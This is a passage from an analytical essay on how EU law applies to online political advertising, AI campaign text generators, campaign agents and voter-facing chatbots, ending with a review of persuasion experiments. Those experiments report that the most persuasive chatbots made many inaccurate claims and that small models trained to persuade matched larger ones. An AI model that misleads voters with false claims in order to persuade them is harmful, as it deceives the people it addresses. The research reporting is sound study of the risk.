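Dachwitz (2026), in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, a commentary for the German site netzpolitik.org, sees the companies' ban on political ads as a continuation of an old strategy. Former Facebook employee Sarah Wynn-Williams recalls in a memoir that lobbyist Joel Kaplan proposed in 2014 to protect the company from regulation by making politicians dependent on its advertising. In heise's *Legal expert*, the lawyer Jessica Flint suggests that Meta and Google wanted to test boundaries and may also have feared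 that the new disclosures would expose earlier failures to comply. One memoir and one lawyer's inference are weak evidence of motive. They are also compatible with Meta's own account, because a company can find a rule burdensome and also hope that withdrawing political ads will get it changed.

It is hard to say whether the exit is temporary. In November 2025, Sifaoui expected something like what followed the GDPR, when companies first retreated, then returned selectively and gradually built the systems they needed. In September 2026 the two companies were still out of the market, and Who Targets Me doubted that they would come back even if the EU revised the law. Sifaoui also found that several other platforms had quietly tightened their advertising rules, sometimes beyond the EU. On 4 November 2026, Commissioner Michael McGrath hosted the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on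 the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026), a meeting with stakeholders on early experience, legal clarity and easier compliance.

### What parties and associations lost

Who Targets Me counted about €14 million in online advertising by German parties and other political actors in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The AfD accounted for 2.75% of the spending on the major platforms. The Greens spent around ten times as much, and the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats roughly five times as much each. The parties that had advertised most therefore lost the most from the ban, and the group concludes that the ban probably helped to shape the AfD's result in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026.

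The spending figures support the first half of that argument much better than the second. They show who lost a tool, but not how many votes it had been winning. A year earlier, the same group, Who Targets Me, had written in *Meta and Google's Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* (2025) that people mostly overrated the persuasive power of Facebook advertisements.

Small organisations complain more about paperwork. Table.Media's *Political advertising* (2025) gives the example of a local Social Democrat branch that would have to print a QR code on a flyer about saving an outdoor swimming pool, linking to a full account of sponsor, cost and funding. The example probably overstates the duty. If the branch writes the flyer itself and members deliver it, the work is in-house and the labelling duty does not apply. The preamble also lists printing among the services that can be purely ancillary.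 If the branch pays a newspaper to carry the same text, the duty does apply. A volunteer treasurer may well not know the difference, which is a fair criticism of the law even where its text is lenient.

Similar worries continued after the guidelines appeared. VIBSS, an advice service for German sports clubs, warned in *Neue EU-Regeln für politische Werbung* (2026) that the rules could affect clubs that take a position on the Cologne, Rhine and Ruhr region's Olympic bid. In Ireland, politicians' notices in newspapers and on posters now need a QR code and a statement of cost, according to an *Irish Independent* report quoted by the blogger WorldbyStorm in *Transparency rules around political advertising in Ireland* (2026). A year after the rules took full effect, the Irish electoral commission was still examining "issues specific to Ireland's implementation".

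Sandro Gozi, who steered the regulation through the European Parliament, told Table.Media that it was a "system change" and that resistance was to be expected. EPD wants stronger enforcement, but it would exempt advocacy, fundraising and issue campaigns by civil society organisations when they pose no risk to elections. That exemption would help the sports clubs but not the councillor with the Christmas greeting, because the greeting falls under the test of who is behind the message.

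### What monitors found in Hungary

Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 was an early test of the platforms' bans. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a human rights network, monitored Meta, Google and TikTok from late October 2025 to 20 February 2026, the day before the official campaign began. Its report, *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), combines its own searches with the work of the think tank Political Capital and the news outlets Lakmusz and 444. Liberties does not oppose the law, and its *Feedback on the draft Commission Guidance* (2025) called clear and enforceable transparency rules essential to free and fair elections. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), written with researchers from Political Capital, covers the period up to election day. The table gives both groups' figures for Facebook.

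| Facebook pages | Period | Paid advertisements | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pages presented as lifestyle, infotainment or regional news, promoting videos of Bence Tuzson, then justice minister and a candidate | 9 October 2025 to 26 January 2026 | 1,257 | Classed 45 (4%) as political |
| "Not Our War", a page with only AI-generated videos about war | To mid-February 2026 | 129 | Removed 15, reportedly for violent images |
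| Pages of 407 politicians and organisations linked to three parties | 1 January to 11 February 2026 | 457, of which 456 came from Fidesz pages | Had classed 31% of the Fidesz advertisements as political by 13 February and 71% by 16 February |
| "Kutyakalandok" ("Dog Adventures"), a page promoting five AI-generated videos | 20 February to 10 April 2026 | 121 | Classed all as political and removed individual ones, but the operators relaunched them |

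The monitors picked pages with known or suspected links to politicians, so the figures cannot show what share of all political advertising in Hungary got past the ban. They do show that Meta was slow and inconsistent in handling pages that deserved a close look. Near-identical advertisements sometimes received different classifications. When Meta removed a "Kutyakalandok" advertisement, the same video was back under a new number by the next day in 96% of the cases Alliance4Europe observed. "Not Our War" had a few hundred followers, but paid promotion brought several of its videos to hundreds of thousands of people, without a political label or any notice that they were AI-generated.

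Meta, one of the world's richest companies, could not reliably sort political from other advertisements, but this supports the objection less than it first appears to. The largest party sample consisted of pages that belonged to Fidesz politicians and organisations. Under the regulation their advertisements are political because of who placed them, unless they are purely private or commercial, so nobody has to weigh seven factors. Liberties points out that Meta had verified many candidates before the ban and could have blocked their pages. The English version of Meta's policy bans any advertisement by or about a candidate, whereas the Hungarian version can be read as banning only those meant to influence an election, though Liberties allows that this may be a loose translation. In practice Meta seems to have judged each advertisement by its content, a harder method that the law does not require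 for politicians.

Pages with no visible owner are a better example of real legal doubt. Somebody has to prove that "Not Our War" acted on a candidate's behalf, or that its videos were liable and designed to sway voters. Its advertisements had run only in five municipalities of Tuzson's constituency since the start of February, and its slogan matched earlier government campaigns, so the audience and context factors would both have suggested that the videos were political advertising.

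Google did worse than Meta at removing political advertisements, and worse still at keeping records of them. Political Capital reported 15 advertisements to Google with much the same content as ones Meta had already taken down, and Google removed none. Google has also removed its old archive, and it deletes terminated advertisements from its public transparency pages. Those pages have no keyword search, so researchers must already suspect an advertiser and check its advertisements before they are deleted. An earlier Liberties study found that Google had also moved 60–70% of the advertisements it once labelled political into other categories. Meta merged its political archive into its general one but kept removed advertisements visible behind a warning screen.

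Under Article 13(3) of the regulation, a publisher that takes down a political advertisement for breaking the publisher's own terms must keep the information on sponsor and spending available for seven years. Liberties, like Bressanelli and Bernardi, wants the Commission to confirm that platforms must still record advertisements caught by a ban. That seems the natural reading, since the platform took money for them. The Commission opened a pilot of the European repository on 12 October 2026, and publishers can use it voluntarily, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). The repository will not by itself restore what Google deleted.

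Hungary was an extreme case, partly because it had not named an authority to enforce the regulation. But in Germany, a few hundred advertisements mentioning parties also got past Meta's ban in the months before the Saxony-Anhalt election. Most reached few people, and few came from official campaigns. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported that Meta rejected such advertisements in Ireland when someone alerted it to them.

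### Where the campaigns went

The exit may push campaigns from paid advertising to unpaid posts, which need no label or notice. A law that reaches too far could then create some of the gaps its other critics complain about.

There is some evidence for this. Campaigners in the three German states that voted in September 2026 told netzpolitik.org that they were putting more effort into memes, popular video formats and their own online communities. Dachwitz argues that this rewards whoever provokes the strongest reactions, because platforms promote posts that people share and quarrel over. In Hungary, influencers friendly to the government travelled with the prime minister to a European summit in December 2025 and posted throughout. Liberties sees a gap in the law here, because small influencers need not file such posts in the European repository. But Article 13 contains no exemption for small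 publishers, and the Commission's draft guidance counted free travel as payment. If the travel was a reward for the posts, the influencers probably had duties as publishers that nobody enforced.

But the German campaigners also moved money to regional media companies and cinemas, and put more into posters and events. Selling a party space in a regional newspaper still counts as a political advertising service, so all the required labels and notices apply. Part of the budget therefore went to outlets at least as well regulated as Facebook had been, and arguably better, since an editor who sells a dozen political advertisements a week can check each one.

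The exit's link to AI use is weaker than its link to unpaid posts. Nobody in this dispute has compared campaigns' use of AI before and after October 2025. American campaigns, which can still buy advertisements from Meta, use AI in almost every part of their work, so European parties would probably have taken it up without the exit. The exit may have changed how they distribute what they make with it. A party that can no longer pay for reach has a reason to produce many more posts and see which ones spread, and AI makes each extra post nearly free.

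Narrowing the law would help only some of its critics. A tighter "liable and designed" test would relieve sports clubs and heating companies, but it would not change the consent rule that Meta complained about. A party's own AI-made posts would also need no more labelling than they do now.

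## Software that writes campaign material

Suppose the Riverland Party's press officer asks the party's text generator for 150 friendly words on farm subsidies. The software returns a headline, some arguments and a closing line. The press officer changes one word and prints the text on the office copier, and members deliver the leaflet to every home in town. The party then runs the same text as a paid advertisement in a regional newspaper. The software wrote almost all of the text, but its maker doesn't know the leaflet exists.

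The party is responsible for what the leaflet says. Article 2 of the European Union's Political Advertising Regulation provides that the regulation does not govern the content of political advertisements, so a false claim about subsidies falls under national law, such as the rules on defamation. It is harder to determine who must tell voters where the message came from, who must keep records of it, and who must check the software.

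### The leaflet and the newspaper advertisement

Preparing a message for a party counts as political advertising even before anyone publishes it. But the regulation's transparency duties apply to services, and Article 3 defines a service as a "self-employed economic activity" normally provided for payment. A press officer employed by the party does not provide such a service. According to Recital 24, in-house activities are "solely relevant for Chapter III", the chapter on targeting. A leaflet written by the press officer therefore needs no label or notice about its funding.

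Chapter III does not apply either, because it covers online targeting and ad delivery, and the members delivered the leaflet by hand to everybody. Nor would it apply if the party put the text on its website for all visitors. *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising* (Calabrese, 2026), a guide for civil society organisations, quotes the Commission's final guidelines of October 2025, under which in-house work that involves no targeting or ad-delivery techniques triggers no Chapter III obligation.

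The newspaper advertisement is different because the newspaper sells the space. As the publisher, it must attach the label and the notice whether a person or a program wrote the text. Neither the label nor the notice shows that software wrote the advertisement. The AI Act has separate labelling rules for some AI content, and Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Commission adopted final guidelines for these rules on 20 July 2026. The Act does not require a label for text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

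The other two laws add little at the writing stage. The Digital Services Act applies to the services that carry the material. The GDPR applies only if the prompt contains personal data, which can easily happen by accident. For example, a press officer who pastes in canvassers' notes and asks for a leaflet that responds to them has processed people's political opinions, and the notes may identify those people.

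### Whether the vendor is an ancillary supplier

The leaflet is in-house work only if the software company is not preparing it for the party. A freelance copywriter who wrote the same 150 words for a fee would be providing a political advertising service. Calabrese reports that the final guidelines name copywriters, design agencies, advertising agencies and political consultancies among those who prepare political advertisements. That list does not mention writing software, so whether the software company provides such a service depends on the exemption for purely ancillary services.

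There is a good case that the vendor is exempt. The exemption covers suppliers with no direct say in what an advertisement contains, how it looks or how others make and spread it, and recital 39 lists "computer services" as an example. Riverland's vendor sells the same subscription to estate agents and schools, and the press officer decides what to ask for and what to keep. The vendor could also argue that it needs no exemption, because Article 3(5) covers a service "consisting of political advertising" and its service consists of generating text about anything. If Article 3(5) covered this service, the vendor might have to ask estate agents whether their property descriptions were political.

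The argument against treating the generator as ancillary is that recital 39 lists services that "could" be ancillary, so each one still has to pass the test. The generator determined the headline, the arguments and the closing line, and it is hard to think of a more direct influence on content. Graphic design is also on the recital's list, yet the guidelines treat design agencies as providers. These positions are consistent only if the exemption depends on what a supplier does for the advertisement, whatever its trade. A designer who resizes a finished poster is then ancillary, whereas an agency that thinks up the poster is not, and the generator is closer to the agency. Selling software does not settle the matter either, because Calabrese's summary also includes ad networks and ad exchanges, which are largely software businesses, among the providers that deliver advertisements.

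The vendor of Riverland's general-purpose generator probably has the better argument, though more because of Article 3(5) than recital 39. If influence on content were enough, the regulation would also cover a translation program or a library of stock photographs. The argument is much weaker for a vendor that sells software specifically for campaigns, tunes it on the party's old leaflets and advertises text that wins votes. That vendor's service consists of preparing political advertising, and customers pay for its influence on the content. An agency whose own staff typed the prompts could not avoid the duties by selling "software access", because the regulation's clause on artificial contracts puts them on whoever provides the service in substance.

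Whether the vendor is a provider matters less than the dispute suggests. Even if it were, the leaflet would carry no label, because the labelling duty falls on publishers and the party's members are not a publisher. The vendor would have to obtain a declaration that the work was political and record which advertisement it worked on, what it charged, where the money came from and who the sponsor was. It would not have to keep the prompts or drafts. For the newspaper advertisement, the published costs would probably include a share of the subscription fee.

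The main gain would be for enforcement. National authorities can demand information from providers of political advertising services, so they could ask someone outside a party how the party produced its advertisements.

### Why a tone checker gets stricter treatment than a text generator

Under the AI Act, the vendor's main concern is Point 8(b), which classifies systems as high-risk if they are meant to influence votes and their output reaches people directly. The European Commission's draft guidelines exclude text generators from this category, giving the example of software that drafts slogans and communications "to be reviewed and delivered by a political party" and does not spread them itself. The Commission reasons that such software helps prepare campaign material and is not intended to influence the outcome of an election.

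The reason is weak, because a slogan generator sold to political parties has hardly any purpose except winning votes. The exposure condition is a stronger basis. The software gives its text to party staff, who decide what voters see, so voters are not directly exposed to its output. The Commission relies on this condition for back-office tools, such as software that schedules rallies or predicts which past donors will give again, and it lists text generators in the same group. But a voter who reads the Riverland leaflet reads the software's output with one word changed, so whether that voter counts as directly exposed depends on a review that may have taken the press officer ten seconds.

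The Commission treats a tone checker differently. This is software that goes through a text which a person has already written, marks unclear or counterproductive wording and suggests alternatives. The Commission accepts that one could argue such a tool is intended to influence an election, and then lets it out through Article 6(3). That article exempts systems that fall within a high-risk category but do not materially influence a decision. It offers four grounds:

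- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgment;
- it prepares for an assessment that comes later.

The tone checker qualifies on the second ground, which the Commission reads narrowly. A person must have finished the work first, and the software may refine the result but not replace it. If the press officer writes "subsidy cheats" and the checker proposes "unfair subsidies", the exemption should hold. If the checker returns a leaflet with a different argument, it has done more than improve the officer's text. The exemption also does not apply if the system profiles people, for example by adjusting the wording to its predictions about each reader.

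Software that changes the text less is regulated more strictly. The maker of a text generator has no obligations under the high-risk rules because the tool is outside the high-risk category. A tone checker is in the category but exempt, and under the draft the exemption comes with self-assessment, registration and monitoring. A checker that rewrites too much loses the exemption, but by then it resembles a text generator and may be outside the category. The draft does not explain the difference. A vendor whose product does both jobs has an incentive to call it a drafting tool.

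### The rule on linked systems

Much of the newer campaign software does several jobs, and the Commission's rule on linked systems, described earlier as a safeguard against evasion, applies to it. The Commission treats several AI systems as one when they work together and their joint output materially influences an individual decision. It extends this to agentic systems, which carry out a chain of actions with little supervision, if the linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A part that would be exempt on its own loses the exemption unless it is genuinely separable, the provider supplies it independently, and it does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

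The rule probably covers elections, because a vote is an individual decision and the Commission applies the rule to every use case in Annex III. Still, the phrase "individual decision" fits a welfare claim better than an election, and the draft's example is an application for public benefits.

How far the rule applies depends on what the software does after writing the text. The table shows the likely results for four designs under the current draft.

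| What the software does | Vendor's likely position under the Political Advertising Regulation | Point 8(b) of the AI Act | What human review changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts text for staff | Ancillary or outside the definition if the tool is general; doubtful if the vendor built it for campaigns | Outside | Review is part of what the tool is for; staff who skip it do not change its class |
| Drafts, then tests on simulated voters | As above | Probably outside | Little |
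| Drafts, then tests on real voters | Probably a provider, if it places the versions | Probably high-risk | Does not take the tool out |
| Drafts, posts and optimises | Probably a provider | High-risk | Does not take the tool out; the AI Act then requires human oversight |

The generator only drafts text, and Riverland's staff may well stop reading the drafts by the last week of the campaign. That would not make the generator high-risk, because its class depends on the purpose the vendor states, and the vendor did not describe posting text unread. Whether the product provides for human review therefore affects its class much more than whether the party's staff actually review the drafts.

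This also resolves an apparent contradiction in the Commission's draft. The Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system, and that a provider cannot escape the category simply by requiring some. Yet its example of a harmless text generator mentions review by the party. The two statements are consistent if the generator is harmless because it stops at producing text, rather than because the party reviews it. On that reading, a program that hands over text is a drafting tool, while one that publishes it is a publishing tool even if somebody has to click "approve" first.

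A generator might write twenty versions of the subsidy advertisement, test them and pick the best. If it scores them against simulated voters or the results of past campaigns, only party staff see its output. The nearest item on the Commission's list is software that selects topics for a campaign to focus on, which is outside the category. EPD has asked for the category to include voter analysis that feeds straight into messages, which would probably bring in some tools that both draft and test.

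Software that tests the versions by showing them to real people must publish them to do so, so it falls outside the Commission's exclusion for text generators, which covers only those that do not spread the material. Voters see the output directly, and the test is meant to find the wording that influences them. A careful press officer could read all twenty versions beforehand, but the software would still select which one reached the most people.

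Testing also adds duties under the advertising regulation. An unpublished draft is not a political advertisement, because Article 3(3) covers only material that has been published, delivered or disseminated. Each version that runs in a paid slot is probably a separate advertisement, so twenty versions would need twenty labels. If the software used personal data to choose the test groups, the consent rules for targeting would apply as well.

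**Software that drafts, posts and optimises.** Riverland gives an AI agent access to the party's accounts and a goal, such as raising support among rural voters. The agent writes and publishes posts, tracks the response and writes more of whatever works. This is the clearest case of a high-risk system. The Commission's closest example is software that optimises the targeting and delivery of political advertising, and this agent also writes the posts. Its drafting component would not be high-risk if sold separately, but here it is part of a high-risk system. Adding an approval button would not change the agent's classification, but Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the vendor may have to build something similar anyway.

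The in-house exclusion also protects a party less than it might expect. Besides targeting, Chapter III covers ad-delivery techniques, meaning the automated use of personal data to increase an advertisement's reach or visibility. If the agent times and rewrites its posts according to which followers reacted to earlier ones, the party probably needs those followers' separate consent, even though it has paid no platform. If the agent uses only total views per post, it may well process no personal data, and the party would then need no consent.

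The vendor's position also changes when its software spreads messages, because direct control over dissemination rules out ancillary status. If Riverland installs the agent and runs it alone, the party can still say that its unpaid posts are in-house work. If the vendor runs the agent as a service, the party is paying somebody to spread its messages, even though the platform charges nothing. A strict authority could then treat the vendor as a publisher and require labels on posts that would need none if an employee uploaded them.

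### What the vendor's terms can change

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so a vendor can influence the classification by how it describes the system. But under the European Commission's chapter on general principles, if a vendor presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Riverland's vendor does not need to exclude drafting leaflets, because that is not a high-risk use. If the product can also publish posts and hold conversations by itself, however, the vendor takes a risk by not excluding high-risk uses, even though most of its customers are schools and estate agents.

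Business groups object to this breadth. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported their warning that the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI.

Under the draft, a ban on political use in the terms of service does not protect a vendor whose examples or marketing promote that use, for instance with "win your election" templates. A vendor that clearly forbids campaigning in all its materials should be safe even if some customers ignore the rule. The candidates for the US Congress who paid for OpenAI subscriptions did not necessarily breach that company's limits on campaign use, because a candidate's office also writes letters and keeps accounts.

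Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. Suppose the vendor consistently rules out election campaigning, but a Riverland volunteer connects the generator to a scheduling tool and lets the two run the party's accounts. The vendor has done what the Commission asks. The party, with its few paid staff, would owe the risk management, technical documentation and human oversight that the Act requires of providers. Strict terms therefore protect the vendor but can leave the heaviest duties with the organisation that has the least expertise. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how Article 25 works in practice.

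Those duties start only after Riverland's election. Even large vendors have had few published standards to help them prepare. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the AI Act, but in October 2026 the European Parliament's research service listed only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The examples of the text generator and the tone checker could still change in the final guidelines. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) did not list a final version among the developments it reported on 24 November. Until one is adopted, a vendor that wants to add a "publish" button to a text generator has to guess whether the final text will still require the party to deliver the material as well as review it. The European Commission may also update the examples after adoption. The compliance company Secure Privacy expects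 market surveillance authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a vendor that departs from it will need to document its reasons.

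## Campaign chatbots that talk to voters

Riverland's text generator drafts text for the party's staff, but the chatbot on the party's website answers voters directly. It writes a new answer for each visitor, whether the question is about farm subsidies or the bus to the hospital. Nobody at the party reads the answers first, and probably no two visitors get the same wording. The label, notice and archive requirements in the Political Advertising Regulation are designed for advertisements that look the same to everyone who sees them. A conversation has no fixed form, so it is unclear whether the regulation covers it and, if it does, what a publisher would have to label.

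### Which part of a conversation is the advertisement

The European Union's regulation defines a political advertisement as an instance of political advertising that is published, delivered or disseminated "by any means". Sending a reply to one voter is a form of delivery, and the definition has no minimum audience or exception for messages the voter asked for. Because Riverland is a party, the subject of the reply hardly matters. Even the bot's answer to "When do the polls open?" probably counts, because the exemption for practical voting information covers only official sources.

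Canvassing isn't labelled because party volunteers do in-house work, so there is no publisher who could be required to label it. The definition of political advertising is wide enough to include what they say on the doorstep. So even if a chat is more like a canvasser's visit than an advertisement, the lack of labels on canvassing doesn't show that chats fall outside the definition.

If a conversation can be an advertisement, the publisher's duties depend on how much of it counts as one.

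| What counts as the advertisement | Where the label goes | What the notice says about money | What an archive entry would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reply | On every message | The cost of one reply, perhaps a fraction of a cent | One answer, without the question that prompted it |
| Each conversation | At the start of the chat or in the first text message | A share of the vendor's fee | A transcript, including the voter's own words |
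| The bot as a whole | On the chat window or in the bot's introduction | The whole fee | Sponsor, dates and sums, but nothing the bot told voters |

Article 11 requires a label on "each political advertisement", which supports the first row. But the regulation also recognises a political advertising campaign, a series of linked advertisements under one contract with common preparation, sponsorship or funding. One bot's replies fit that description well, and the notice already has to give the amount spent on the campaign where relevant. A sensible authority would probably accept a label on the opening message with a link to one notice for the whole bot. Some problems would remain. For example, a label has to stay in place when people pass an advertisement on, but a screenshot of the bot's fifth reply would not show it.

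Archiving a chatbot is harder. From an entry for the whole bot, a journalist could learn who paid for it, but not whether it promised one village a new clinic and told the next that money was short. Transcripts would show this, but they would also reveal the political views of everyone who used the bot. A better entry might contain the bot's instructions and the documents it draws on. The regulation does not require these, but Article 12 lets the Commission add items to the notice in response to technological developments, so it could require a link to a bot's instructions without new legislation.

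### The party's own bot, a vendor's bot and phone calls

The label may never be required on a party's own website. Liberties (2025) told the Commission that messages a party's employees produce and spread themselves are still political advertising, and that the draft guidance was unclear on this. Even if such messages are political advertising, nobody holds the role of publisher on the party's own site.

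However, a small firm built Riverland's bot. It chose the model, wrote the instructions and loaded the party's programme, all of which directly influence what the bot tells voters. The firm is therefore probably a provider of political advertising services, which must keep records for seven years. If it handed over the finished bot, the party now runs it and still does not have to provide a label. If the firm instead hosts and runs the bot for a monthly fee, visitors see the same chat window, but the party is paying partly for delivery of the replies, and the firm begins to look like a publisher.

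A vendor that texts voters on a campaign's behalf is a much clearer case. If a company like Convos sold its service to a European party, it would send the first text and write the replies for a fee. Because a publisher can deliver advertising "through any medium", the vendor would count as one, and its first text would need a label and a link to the notice. The smallest firms are exempt from the seven-year storage duties only if advertising is a marginal part of their business, so a company that sells campaign bots would not qualify.

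Recital 48 exempts messages and telephone calls from the transparency rules only "provided that no political advertising service is involved". The exemption covers volunteers who work through a phone list and supporters who message their friends, but not a party that hires a calling firm, because the firm's work is such a service. A party whose own staff set up an AI caller with general voice software can probably still rely on the recital.

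The recital does not limit the number of calls. Volunteers can make a limited number in an evening, but "Ashley" made thousands for a single congressional candidate. A party's own chatbot therefore gets an exemption that makes most sense for human callers. The exemption covers only the transparency rules, so the rules on targeting with personal data still apply.

When a vendor makes the calls, the label has to work over the phone. The caller could name the sponsor and the election at the start, then read out a web address for the notice or text it afterwards.

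The ePrivacy Directive (2002/58/EC), an older law that the regulation does not change, gives voters some protection. It requires prior consent for direct marketing by automated calling systems or by electronic mail, which includes text messages. National laws differ on whether a party's appeals to voters count as direct marketing. Where these appeals do, a party would need each voter's consent before an AI system called them, whether or not the party had hired a vendor.

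### What the AI Act adds

The European Commission's draft guidelines are clearer about chatbots than about text generators. They list a chatbot or "virtual spokesperson" as high-risk when political actors use it to simulate political dialogue and persuade voters to support a candidate or policy. The exclusion that can cover text generators does not apply, because voters read the output directly. The Article 6(3) exemption is also unlikely to apply, since persuasion is not a narrow or preparatory task, and a bot that profiles voters cannot qualify for the exemption at all. EPD welcomed the fact that the classification does not depend on who uses the system, so an advocacy group's bot is treated the same as a party's.

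Riverland could reply that its bot only answers questions about the programme. The draft excludes politically neutral bots that inform voters on behalf of election authorities, but a party's bot can hardly be neutral about the party. A plain search tool that quotes passages from the programme and refuses to argue might still be excluded. Riverland would lose that defence if it advertised the tool as a way to win over undecided voters. It might also lose it by using the tool to remind supporters to vote, because the Commission counts turnout as voting behaviour. The draft is less clear about a bot that argues for a policy when no vote is near, because its example mentions support for a "policy" but elsewhere it requires a link to an election or referendum.

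The high-risk duties start only in December 2027, so at Riverland's election in May 2027 the main AI Act rule for the bot will be Article 50(1), which has applied since August 2026. It requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the interaction begins, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. It may be obvious when a box on a website is marked "Ask our AI assistant", but it is much less likely to be obvious in a text message signed with a candidate's first name or a phone call from a fluent voice.

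The disclosure duty falls on the provider, so a vendor in the EU could not leave disclosure to its customers, as Convos does in the United States. Riverland had its bot developed and runs it under the party's name, so the party is the provider. Article 50(1) does not require the bot to tell voters whom it works for, who paid for it or that its purpose is to persuade them. This is clear enough on a party's website, but voters who get a text from a bot that the party runs itself may learn little more than that a machine is writing.

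Under Article 25, a campaign that adapts someone else's product can become its provider, as in the earlier example of the volunteer who connected a text generator to a scheduling tool. A campaign also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk, or puts its own name on one, unless a contract allocates the duties differently.

A Riverland candidate might instruct an ordinary AI assistant to speak as the candidate and win votes, then publish the link. Even without writing any code, the candidate would have changed the assistant's intended purpose, and after December 2027 would have a provider's duties.

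Under Article 25(2), the original supplier normally has to give the new provider the information and technical access needed to comply, but not if it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A candidate who ignored such a ban would therefore have to write the technical documentation without any right to the supplier's help. The supplier could also cut off access, as OpenAI did with the bot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

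### What voters reveal in their replies

A visitor who types "I voted for you last time, but I'm worried about the hospital" has told the party how they voted. Less direct remarks can also fall under the GDPR's special protection, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that it covers data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. To handle the chat, the party needs both an ordinary legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and an exception to the ban on processing political opinions.

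Explicit consent is the safest exception. The party has to ask for it before the chat begins, explain what it will do with the answers, and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. Typing a message does not count as explicit consent. Consent to receive an answer also does not allow the party to store a voter's views and use them to shape later messages, as the American bots in NPR's account do. The party has to ask for that separately, and many visitors would presumably refuse.

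Political parties also have their own exception in Article 9(2)(d), which lets a non-profit body with a political aim process data about its members, former members and people in regular contact with it. The body must have suitable safeguards and cannot disclose the data externally without those people's consent. This could cover a members' helpdesk, but not first-time visitors or strangers whom the party texts. The ban on external disclosure also creates a difficulty when each message passes through a vendor's and a model supplier's servers.

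Member states can pass laws that allow such processing for reasons of substantial public interest, and the GDPR's preamble mentions parties that compile data on political opinions during elections. Spain passed such a provision in 2018, but its Constitutional Court struck it down the following year, partly because the law lacked adequate safeguards. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public does not cover private chats.

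A bot that doesn't ask for names and deletes each chat immediately reduces the data protection risk, though it still processes what voters write for a few seconds. But deletion removes the evidence of what the bot told people. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and an authority investigating a false promise would want the transcript. Any record detailed enough to check what the bot said would also contain information about a voter's political views. If the bot adapts its arguments to views a voter has revealed, it may also fall under the advertising regulation's much stricter targeting rules.

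### What the persuasion experiments found

Two large studies from December 2025 give the best-known evidence of what these conversations can do. In one, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to chat with a bot that supported one of the candidates in a national election (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Cornell University release). The US experiment involved more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election. A bot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a bot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, the bots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

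In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that each American chat had only three rounds of messages and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. They estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. The comparison is rough, since a shift on a 100-point scale of support is not the same as a change in votes.

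In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They collected 76,977 responses from UK adults who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. They compared people's views before and after the chat with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model, and talking to GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. In a follow-up on GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

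These results conflict with *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's team had a very large sample and found the advantage with two different models, so its result is probably more reliable.

The bots mostly persuaded people with facts, or what looked like facts. Bots told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than bots simply told to persuade. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less than half a percentage point on average, though the EU's strictest advertising rules are about personal data. Training models to persuade had a larger effect. It made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as persuasive as a standard version of GPT-4o, so a campaign can have a persuasive bot without a leading supplier's permission. Vargiu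 and Nai want future campaign rules to require openness about such training, which neither the advertising label nor Article 50(1) requires.

The most persuasive models were often less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the team estimated a shift of 15.9 percentage points, with nearly 30% of the claims inaccurate. This is probably because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of true ones. The inaccuracy itself does not seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more convincing. Lin and colleagues found that bots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although every bot had instructions to keep to the facts.

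As with the leaflet, Riverland would be responsible for a false claim by its bot only under national law. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but it does not define accuracy as telling voters the truth.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human persuaders in text chats with 6,923 people. The AI beat professional canvassers and beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 percentage points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and replies of about 50 words. A bot that sends short text messages may therefore be no more persuasive than a very good human, though it can talk to thousands of people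 at once.

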